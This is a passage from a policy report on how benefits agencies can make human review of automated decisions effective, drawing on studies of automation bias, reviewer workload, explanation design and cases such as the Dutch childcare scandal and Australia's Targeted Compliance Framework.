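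This plan would miss most of the wrong awards. The sample would cover 4,500 of the 84,000 awards and contain about 190 of the 3,600 wrong ones. Even if reviewers spotted every error in it, about 3,400 wrong awards would continue, unless they found a common cause.

The plan also has little slack. If applications rose by a quarter and the refusal rate stayed the same, reviewing the refusals would take all 30,000 hours. Losing four of the 20 reviewers would leave no hours for sampling, training or practice. If the same staff also decide the hardship requests, no hours are left even in a normal year, which is a reason to review only the savings refusals in full.

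### Protecting the time

An agency can set a workload ceiling, which limits how many cases a manager may assign to one reviewer. At 40 minutes per case, six hours of review a day allows nine cases. An auditor can check this against the records, and a reviewer can turn down a tenth case without arguing. But nine refusals for missing documents might take a morning, while one self-employed person's accounts might take all day. Managers may also start to treat nine as a quota. It is therefore better to set the ceiling in hours and base it on timed trials in which reviewers work carefully and nobody counts their output. Reviewers' current speed is a poor guide because it may already reflect pressure to hurry.

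Reviewing fewer cases in more depth gives staff time to phone a claimant or request a document, which they can rarely do in 15 minutes, but it leaves the other cases unreviewed. More time may achieve less than managers hope. The office could test this by giving the same 300 cases to two groups of reviewers, one with 15 minutes per case and the other with 40, and comparing how many errors each group corrects. The test would take 275 hours of review time. If both groups found the same errors, the office could shorten the reviews and cover more cases.

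Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend dedicated oversight jobs, with enough time to analyse and overturn the software's decisions. Separate review time protects reviewers from interruptions by phone calls and new applications. But people who only check software all year may get bored and lose touch with claimants. Staff could alternate between weeks of review and weeks of ordinary casework. Managers will be tempted to cancel the review weeks whenever a backlog builds up. The office should therefore require them to get approval for any cancellation from someone not responsible for clearing the backlog.

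Finally, when reviewers cannot take on more cases, the office can delay decisions instead of letting the software issue unchecked refusals. The EDPS cites a warning that human slowness can cancel out the speed of an algorithm, and in benefits the delay falls on people who need money. The delay may be shorter than managers fear. The office normally reviews about 700 refusals a week. If 1,000 a week arrived for a month, about 1,200 would be waiting at the end, and the last of those claimants would get an answer in less than two weeks. To avoid any queue, reviewers would have to cut each review from 40 minutes to 28. Some offices might reasonably choose shorter reviews for a month, but a permanent increase in cases calls for more reviewers or fewer automated refusals.

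An agency can more easily justify slowing down when it is the one asking for money, because a late debt notice rarely harms the person who receives it. The Department of Human Services could have kept sending only as many notices as its officers could investigate. The Royal Commission thought the 20,000 or so files staff had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the overpaid money.

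## Whether reviewers notice when the system is wrong

A reviewer with the authority and time to correct a wrong refusal still has to notice that it is wrong. Psychologists studied this problem among pilots and doctors long before agencies had machine-learning software. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained automation bias as a problem of attention. People are most likely to skip their own checks when they already have a lot to think about.

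Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, such as by signing a refusal based on savings that belong to someone else. In an error of omission, the reviewer lets a wrong award go through because the software raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to disregard good advice, often because they have seen the software make a mistake.

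De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, where someone could in principle find the right answer, while studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern predictions of what people will do. Checking a benefit claim is more like diagnosis, so the hypothetical benefits office should probably worry more about reviewers who accept too many of the system's outputs. An employment service that predicts who will find work may have more trouble with reviewers who reject too many.

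### Following advice that fits expectations

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, 605 and 904 members of the public judged teachers and received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This is selective deference, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches what they already believe.

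Neither pattern appeared in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

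The study tested for automation bias by comparing an algorithm with a human expert, so people who deferred heavily to both would show no bias. Its result therefore doesn't mean that officials check what software tells them.

A later experiment did find a difference between human and AI advice, but only when the advice was too harsh. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score. Some experts read that a person had given the score, others that an AI had. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was attributed to AI. The attribution made no significant difference when the score was too lenient.

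A refusal resembles the harsh score, so reviewers may correct refusals less when they know that software produced them. DWP does not tell employees which claims its model referred, which may help. This practice would be harder to copy where reviewers need to know the software's limits, as the UK regulator's draft guidance expects them to.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with professionals, though not with officials. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. One group decided alone, one had advice from a machine-learning system that ignored gender and nationality, and one had advice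 from a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the second system could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference. Participants followed both systems equally, and neither closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more money by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion.

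Yet people who saw the discriminatory system's advice discriminated against women, while people deciding alone slightly favoured them. Advice can evidently distort many decisions even if reviewers often reject it, which is another reason not to treat a high override rate as proof of good review. In interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

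A hiring experiment at the University of Washington appears to contradict this, since participants' choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions they saw. But HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the qualified candidates all had equal credentials, and that names and affiliations signalled their race. The files therefore gave participants no reason to disagree with the suggestions. In the European experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, and participants had their own views on which of these mattered.

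*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's reference to automation bias. The European results suggest that training needs to do more than warn reviewers about automation bias. A warning alone could even encourage them to reject good outputs they dislike. Reviewers also need to know which facts justify an override and which, such as a claimant's nationality, do not.

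### The screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that officials can catch errors in real work comes from Allegheny County, the exception that Green mentions. Call screeners there decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a machine-learning tool that uses administrative records on everyone involved to score each call from 1 to 20. If its model put a child's risk of removal from the home at 18 or above, the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

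The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the model wrong values, often zeros where there should have been a history. In a study of 11,802 calls, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. If screeners had followed the tool blindly, calls with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was right.

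When a call's displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, screeners sent it to investigation almost 60% of the time, compared with only about 30% for other calls in that range. The results of the investigations suggest that the screeners were right. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

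Screeners had less success with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Some of these families may have needed an investigation for other reasons, but others probably faced one because of a database fault. Screeners may also fear missing an abused child more than investigating a family needlessly. In a benefits office, where managers worry about overpayments, a similar fear could make reviewers better at catching wrong awards than wrong refusals.

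De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several things that the screeners had and many reviewers lack:

- They took the call, so they had information that the model never received.
- They could open the original records, which still showed the correct history, and had time to read them.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

According to a whistleblower, Robodebt's officers were not free to check the evidence. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary of a case can't catch an error in the summary. Staff hired after the software was introduced may also lack the training the screeners had.

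This study cannot show which of these advantages mattered most, because nobody varied them. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. But the study examined trained staff making decisions about real children, which no laboratory experiment can reproduce.

### People and software together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do well where people were better than the AI, presumably because those people could tell when to ignore it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* similarly concludes that people tend to make results less accurate when the AI is more expert than they are.

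The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023, mostly before people worked with large language models. A newer experiment had a better result. Courts in Los Angeles County receive up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, where the debtor usually hasn't responded. Staff have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an older language model. It recommends whether a case meets each requirement and cites the supporting passage or table in the file.

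The study randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant, in up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone or students without it, but these differences could be due to chance.

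Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and the students' success at finding defects varied with the type of defect. When a request asked for more than the original claim allowed, unaided students caught the problem in 11 of 18 reviews and assisted students in 17 of 18. When the debtor's address had a defect, unaided students caught it in 13 of 19 reviews and assisted students in 12 of 19.

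The comparison with the court may matter more to an agency. The court had rejected none of the 92 cases in a sample, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Students working without the assistant caught eight of 11 such defects. They had a checklist of requirements and more than twice as much time as the court, and Worledge and colleagues think both helped. An agency could give its reviewers a checklist and more time without buying an assistant.

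Experts were less successful in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors among the system's outputs and asked experts how far they agreed with each output. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They were better at noticing something the system had wrongly reported (51%) than something it had missed (40%), probably because a reviewer can check a statement against the evidence but has to search for an omission.

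The experts changed their own ratings after 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct outputs. The 21% isn't necessarily worrying, because keeping a rating is often the right response to an incorrect output. The 17% suggests that the experts also gained little from correct outputs.

Some reviewers cannot catch errors because they do not know the answer themselves. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people claim food assistance and other benefits. Unaided, they answered 49% of the questions correctly. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot for such caseworkers improved their accuracy by 40% on average, and most in difficult cases, in an evaluation led by the chatbot's developer. But a caseworker who needs a chatbot to answer a question is badly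 placed to check its answer, which may well be wrong. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test on US food assistance, the best model answers 76.93% of the questions correctly.

None of these experiments tested reviewers of fixed-rule benefits software. Such software may seem more trustworthy because it always applies the same rule, so reviewers may check the data less carefully.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

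*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the role of human operators in automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave those people to monitor the automation and do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which tends to be the hardest part. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators may also lose the skill to take over because they rarely practise it.

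Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who watched dials, a benefits reviewer reads files and makes decisions all day. But the reviewer also sees long runs of correct results. At nine cases a day, a 5% error rate means about one wrong result every two working days, and a 0.5% rate means about one a month. At the lower rate, a reviewer who catches 44% of errors would find one roughly every ten weeks. In between, the software would be right in almost every case the reviewer checked.

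People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures similar to baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a bank statement is a different task, so the percentages won't be the same in a benefits office, but reviewers there probably also miss more errors when errors are rare.

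People also seem to rely more on automation when it works well. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a public-sector guide based on 35 systematic reviews, reports that overtrust tends to get worse as automation improves and affects experts as much as novices. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people came to rely on a system that gave direct answers. When it later gave wrong answers, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

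When errors are rare, even a reviewer whose attention never faded would raise more false alarms than there are errors. The table applies the rates from *EduPanel* to 10,000 outputs. It assumes that a reviewer investigates every output they doubt, that each investigation takes 40 minutes, and that it always establishes whether the output is wrong.

| Error rate | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs doubted (44%) | Right outputs doubted (10%) | Doubts that are justified | Hours of investigation per error found |
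|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 220 | 950 | 19% | 3.5 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 22 | 995 | 2% | 31 |

Reviewers who doubt a result should therefore investigate it before deciding whether to override it. At the lower error rate, reviewers who changed every result they doubted would overturn about 45 correct results for each wrong one they corrected.

The lower error rate is still much better for claimants. Even without review, 600 of the office's 120,000 decisions a year would be wrong instead of 6,000. But general review is less likely to help the people affected by those 600, so the office would do better to concentrate its reviewers' attention.

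Focusing reviewers' attention is easier when errors follow a pattern, as they often do in fixed-rule software. For example, software with a 0.5% error rate may get half of all joint accounts wrong and everything else right. A reviewer who receives only joint accounts then sees errors in half of the cases. Deliberately adding errors to the cases under review also makes wrong outputs less rare.

Telling reviewers to check everything can backfire. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, groups of three had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many participants started checking every answer, which would have left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or focus on borderline cases.

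### What to show reviewers, and when

Agencies often try to improve review by explaining the system's output to reviewers, but explanations can make review worse. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learned system. The recommendations did not make the clinicians significantly more accurate overall. Wrong recommendations that came with a simple explanation made them less accurate than they had been without advice. The explanation may have sounded reasonable enough that clinicians stopped looking for other evidence.

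Worledge and colleagues cite this study as one of several that found explanations increased reliance on wrong advice. They instead designed their assistant to link each recommendation to the original document, so that a reviewer can check it faster than they could find the passage themselves. The assistant saved the most time on requirements that otherwise meant searching through many pages. Spatola reports a similar result from a Stanford analysis, which found that explanations reduce overreliance if checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check.

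In the benefits office, the explanation "savings above the limit" doesn't help reviewers catch an error. A link to the bank statement, with both account holders' names highlighted, lets them see the problem in seconds. But the software can highlight only what it has found. If a letter it didn't process proves that the money belongs to the mother, a reviewer who looks only at highlighted passages will miss that proof.

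*Confidence scores* have weaker evidence behind them than their popularity suggests. The EDPS recommends them so that operators can judge how reliable an output is, but does not measure their effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with different forms of AI assistance. When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. This improved their accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy did not rise. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. One form of assistance raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

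These figures cover only statements on which the AI had low confidence, because the researchers let it handle the rest alone. An agency can also use a confidence score this way, to choose which cases go to a person, without displaying it. This won't catch errors that the software makes with high confidence. Fixed-rule software usually has no such score, and compares €12,000 with €10,000 without indicating any uncertainty.

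*Asking smaller questions* also looks promising. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 items about which the AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped them when the AI was right but gave no significant benefit when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers. The benefits office could ask its reviewers "Whose money is in this account?" before showing them the refusal. Reviewers would then spend their time on a question that a person can answer better than the software, and leave the arithmetic to it.

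Zerilli and colleagues go further and recommend dividing tasks clearly between people and software, effectively barring people from changing the parts that software does much better. This is sensible for arithmetic, but applying it to a whole decision would stop reviewers from overriding the system. The approach also depends on the agency knowing in advance which part will go wrong.

*Judging before seeing the recommendation* applies the same idea to the whole case. It is a form of cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that make people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants either decided first, waited for the AI's suggestion, or had to ask for it. As a group, these techniques reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but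 did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

An agency should therefore expect complaints, and some reviewers will enter a careless first answer just to reach the recommendation. Judging first also takes as long as deciding the case unaided. In the benefits office, reviewers already have time for a full review of each savings refusal, so hiding the result until they have recorded the main facts would add little time. In an office with 15 minutes per case, judging first might be practical only for a sample of cases. People can also become attached to their first judgment and reject good advice, as the experts in *EduPanel* may have done.

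Two independent reviewers can catch more errors than one, though none of these experiments measured how many more. If each catches 25% of wrong outputs and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 44%. But if the same misleading screen causes both to miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. A second reviewer who sees the first one's conclusion also isn't independent, because they have another recommendation to defer to.

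With two reviewers, the detection rate depends on how the office handles disagreement between them. If one reviewer's doubt is enough to trigger an investigation, the rate is 44%. If both must agree before anyone can depart from the system's output, it may fall to about 6%, which is worse than with one reviewer.

Worledge and colleagues used independent reviewers to establish the right answers for their court cases. Two trained law students agreed in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement. A third then assessed every case, and the majority answer was used. This worked for 188 cases, but the benefits office reviews 24,000 savings refusals a year. A second full review of each would bring the total review time to 32,000 hours, more than all its staff have. The office has time for a second review of one in ten, which would take 1,600 hours. Most of these should be cases where reviewers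 have to interpret evidence, such as those involving joint accounts or self-employed people's savings. The second reviewer should see the documents but not the system's result or the first reviewer's notes.

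## Keeping the reasons for an outcome available to staff

A reviewer who suspects that a refusal is wrong needs to find out what produced it, but in some agencies no one on staff, however capable, can tell them. The reason may exist but never reach the reviewer's screen. It may be buried in code that stopped matching the law years ago, or only the company that built the software may know it. Some machine-learned models produce scores that cannot be explained briefly. An agency has to know which of these problems it has. A caseworker whose screen shows only a score needs a better screen rather than access to the source code, but a better screen will not help if the code applies a rule that the legislature has changed.

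### A flag without a reason

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a partly machine-learned model that the Dutch tax authorities used from 2013 to look for incorrect applications for childcare benefit. The model had several dozen risk factors. An application received points for each factor it met, according to the factor's weight, and the total was its risk score. The authorities had developed the model by comparing correct and incorrect past applications, and part of it kept adjusting itself in use. Applications with low scores were approved automatically, while those with the highest scores went to a civil servant, who could label the applicant a fraudster.

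According to Amnesty, which cites a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, the civil servant received no information about why the score was high. Because the score was a sum of points, the authorities could presumably have shown staff which factors had contributed to it. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. A civil servant who saw this factor listed would have known that the applicant was under suspicion partly for being foreign, and might have objected, although not everyone would have. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the tax authorities investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

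A reviewer who knows only that a file is suspicious has to search the whole file for a problem, and many files contain some small defect. In the Dutch scheme, a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim all the benefit a family had received. Parents who asked which information was wrong often got no answer.

DWP does not tell its employees when the model has flagged a file, so they have no particular reason to distrust the file. Dutch civil servants knew that a file was under suspicion but not why, which is worse than knowing both or neither.

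An auditor can ask reviewers why they were given a particular file to find out whether they know the reasons for a flag. If they can say only that the system selected it, the agency should send them the factors and the underlying data with the flag. Alternatively, it can hide the flag from reviewers, as the UK Department for Work and Pensions does, and have someone else check whether the factors are lawful.

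That remedy works only if someone in the agency knows the reason and can pass it on. Sweden's public employment service used a neural network, a machine-learned model, to assess how much support job seekers needed. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) found that the network was opaque and that managers' limited technical understanding made transparency harder to achieve. Managers who do not understand a model cannot tell its developers what caseworkers need to see.

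### Code that no longer matches the law

Staff can in principle read the reasons for an outcome in fixed-rule software, but those may be the wrong reasons. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated fixed-rule system, penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions of their benefit. Private employment companies, known as providers, record the failures. A job seeker with repeated failures enters a "penalty zone", where a third failure without a reasonable excuse can end the payment for at least four weeks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and software, and staff at the payments agency, Services Australia, decide whether an excuse is reasonable.

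Until April 2022, the law required the decision-maker to reduce or cancel the payment if there was no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may", so the decision-maker also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for example when a job seeker missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the agencies had not changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. This happened to 964 people before DEWR paused the automatic cancellations in July 2024.

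The officers had investigated each excuse and could explain their view of it, but nobody could truthfully have explained why cancellation was the right response, because nobody had considered the question. DEWR later decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if someone had exercised the discretion, so it had to reconstruct that judgment, in some cases more than three years afterwards. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). By the department's own assessment, then, about two-thirds of the cancellations should not have happened.

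The mistake began when DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and told DEWR that it was "critically important" to meet. At a meeting four days later, DEWR repeated that it did not intend any process to change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had satisfied itself that this was right.

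Quality checks also missed the error. Services Australia checked whether law and policy supported its officers' decisions, but it assumed that the automatic step was lawful. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, the written instructions that programmers work from. These tests could not show whether the rules themselves were lawful. Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed the problem in September 2023, but DEWR took almost ten more months to stop the cancellations.

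The government also hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the software. According to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), one question was whether staff could trace the coded rules back to law and policy. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) found no documented link between the rules and their sources in law and policy. Programmers had often bypassed the part of the software meant to hold the rules and written fixes directly into the code, which left thousands of lines that duplicated or contradicted each other. There was no full register of the design, so any change meant searching several databases by hand.

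DEWR had blamed "IT defects" for three earlier incidents that affected 1,326 people. Deloitte found that in two of the three, the code worked as its designers had intended in 2018, but the designers had translated the rules badly. Deloitte also concluded that the department's oversight arrangements limited its ability to justify individual decisions to the Ombudsman, tribunals and courts.

Deloitte had to correct references in the statement, and in a letter to the head of the department, Deloitte (2025) apologised for the longer final report. That report, published as DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), needed further corrections in February 2026. The review also left out Services Australia's systems and human decision-making, so it covered only part of the path from a missed appointment to a stopped payment. The Ombudsman's separate investigation still supports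 the review on the main point.

Deloitte did not think the errors justified suspending the whole scheme. It put the detected error rate below 0.01%, compared with 5% to 6.5% for manual data processing. This comparison makes the software look better than it was, because the rate covers only the people affected by the three known defects and leaves out the 964 whose payments the agencies cancelled unlawfully. An agency that cannot trace its rules to the law will also have trouble detecting its errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites an analysis in The Guardian that put the number of illegal cancellations at more than 300,000, mostly under a different provision, but has not confirmed that figure.

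DEWR is now repairing the system in stages. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, its head, Duggan, promised in August 2026 to resume each paused penalty only when satisfied that the software and the decision process follow the law. DEWR restarted two penalties on 26 October 2026 and expects to restart the rest in early 2027. It is also mapping and testing every process that could affect a payment. The Point (2026) reports that the government has set aside A$44 million for the repairs, largely to pay for human decision-makers. The 2022 law also required DEWR to adopt safeguards for digital services, but these are still in draft.

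An outsider can test for this problem without reading code by picking a provision the legislature has amended in the past few years and asking for the matching change to the software, or for a signed explanation of why it needed none. In response, DEWR could have produced only statements that it had not intended to change anything.

### Knowledge that stays with a supplier

In 2016, Arkansas began using fixed-rule software to set the weekly hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgment. After the change, an assessor asked a long list of questions, and the software used the answers to place the person in a category with a set number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her hours cut from 56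 a week to 32 and that her assessor could not tell her why.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state. Its lawyer, Kevin De Liban, later co-wrote *Rethinking the Loop*. According to Lecher, the litigation exposed two errors. The software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that ignored problems caused by diabetes, and the software also handled cerebral palsy wrongly. Because of the second error, hundreds of people received the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Someone with the rules, a file and a calculator could have found either error, but the assessors had only the result.

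The lender in the SCHUFA case had a similar problem. In a public agency, the contract with the supplier largely determines how much staff can find out.

Contractors may also hold the facts on which a decision depends. In Australia, contracted providers know the job seekers, but Services Australia officers assess them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the providers' notes were minimal and generic in the cases it examined. Between July and September 2024, officers decided in 51% of 3,820 assessments that the job seeker was not capable of meeting the requirements the provider had set. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was information the job seeker had only just disclosed. Some job seekers may not have told anyone before, while others may have told a provider who did not write it down.

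To find out how much an agency depends on its supplier, a manager can ask staff to recalculate one real result without contacting the company. If they can't, the manager should time how long the supplier takes to explain it. The contract should give the agency:

- the current rules, weights and code in a form its staff can read, and every earlier version that it used on real cases
- a log for each case of the data, the rules applied and the result, which the agency owns and keeps when the contract ends
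- a test copy of the software, in which staff can try invented cases or correct a fact and run a case again
- notice of every change, and the right to refuse it
- an expert who will explain a result to staff within days, and to a court if necessary.

Suppliers may object that this exposes trade secrets, or they may charge more. An agency can agree not to publish the code, but it should not agree to keep the workings from its own reviewers, auditors or a court. A right to see the code is of little use to a small agency where nobody can read it, and a test copy and a few worked examples may help more. Agencies should negotiate these terms before signing, because afterwards the supplier has little reason to agree to them.

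### Models without a short reason

A machine-learned model may combine hundreds of facts about a person, and the effect of each may depend on the others. The only complete explanation of a score is then the whole calculation, which no caseworker can use. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, spent months obtaining such a model, which Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients, and then ran an experiment on it to find out how it treated vulnerable groups. The reporters note that some agencies may not understand the models they deploy.

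Explanation methods offer caseworkers something shorter than the full calculation, but each leaves out something they may need.

| Method | What the caseworker gets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, such as SHAP | The facts that raised or lowered the score, and by how much | What would happen if one of the facts were wrong |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would have produced a different result | Whether the change is possible, or relevant in law |
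| Simpler stand-in model | A short rule that usually gives the same result in similar cases | Whether the real model followed that rule in this case |
| Similar past cases | Earlier cases that resemble this one, with their outcomes | Whether staff decided those cases correctly |
| Text from a language model | A readable explanation | Whether the text describes how the result came about |

The gap in the first row can mislead even a careful caseworker. Suppose a model gives a risk score of 0.9 to applicants who have recently both moved house and changed childcare provider, and 0.1 to everyone else, including those who have done only one of these. If SHAP starts from an applicant who has done neither, it divides the increase of 0.8 equally, so the screen shows 0.4 for the move and 0.4 for the new provider. The caseworker then discovers that the address record is wrong and the applicant never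 moved. Subtracting 0.4 suggests a score of 0.5, which may still look suspicious, but the correct score is 0.1. Staff can learn this only by correcting the address and running the model again, which is one reason to insist on a test copy of the model.

None of these methods provides a legal ground for a decision. If an agency uses a score only to choose which files to open, the reviewer can still give proper reasons for the decision based on the file's contents. An unexplained score is a more serious problem when it determines the outcome, such as how much support a job seeker gets.

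For those decisions, an agency could use a simpler model, such as a short table of points in which the effect of each fact does not depend on the others. The caseworker can then add up the score by hand. A simpler model may be less accurate, so the agency should measure the difference on past cases before choosing one. If the simpler model wrongly denied support to many more people, being easier to explain would not justify using it.

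Amnesty International wants the Dutch government to stop using black-box systems, whose inner workings users cannot see, to detect social security fraud. It also wants a ban on models that keep learning while public bodies use them for decisions with legal effects. If a model adjusts itself every week, staff who rerun a disputed case in March may get a different score from the one used to decide it in January. A ban would prevent this, and an agency that doesn't accept one should at least save each version of the model.

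A manager can check what staff learn from an explanation by giving two caseworkers the same score and the same screen. Each writes down the reason for the score and predicts how it would change if one fact were different. If their answers conflict, or the test copy shows that both predictions are wrong, they are not learning the reason from the explanation. It may still make them more willing to accept the score, as happened with the clinicians who chose antidepressants.

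### Tracing one refusal back to the law

The hypothetical benefits office uses fixed rules, so its staff can trace a refusal completely if the office keeps two kinds of record. A rule register links each rule in the software to its legal source. A decision record lists the data and rules that produced the outcome in one case. If the office refuses the woman with €12,000 in a joint account, a reviewer can use the decision record to find the rules that led to the refusal, and the register to find their legal sources.

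| Record | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | Data used | Balance of €12,000, received from the bank on 3 June; two account holders |
| Decision record | Rule applied | Rule 12, version 4 |
| Decision record | Calculation | €12,000 is more than €10,000, so refuse |
| Rule register | Legal source of rule 12 | Section 14: refuse if "savings belonging to the applicant" exceed €10,000 |
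| Rule register | How the code applies section 14 | Counts the full balance of every account in the applicant's name |
| Rule register | Who approved this reading | Blank |
| Rule register | Test cases | One sole account above the limit, one below it |

The calculation is correct, and the rule has a legal source. But section 14 covers savings that belong to the applicant, and the code counts every account in her name. No lawyer approved that reading, and nobody tested it on a joint account. The reviewer phones the applicant, who sends proof that €5,000 of the money is her mother's. Her own savings are €7,000, so the reviewer awards the benefit and records the reason.

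The records also help people who have not complained. The official responsible for rule 12 can search for every refusal under that rule where the account had more than one holder, and might find 900 from the past year. Without the records, staff would have to open all 24,000 savings refusals to identify them.

If the office has 400 rules and each takes a lawyer and a programmer three hours in total, the first version of the register will take 1,200 hours. That is half of the 2,400 hours left for fixing errors after reviewers write their two-minute notes. An agency with old, heavily patched code like DEWR's would need far longer, because staff would first have to work out what the code does. It could start with the rules that can refuse, reduce or stop a payment.

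A register can also make a bad reading of the law look official. If a lawyer had carelessly approved the reading of section 14, the reviewer might have seen the lawyer's name and accepted the reading without checking it. Reviewers therefore need the text of the statute beside the reading, and they need a way to challenge the reading.

### Retesting when the law changes

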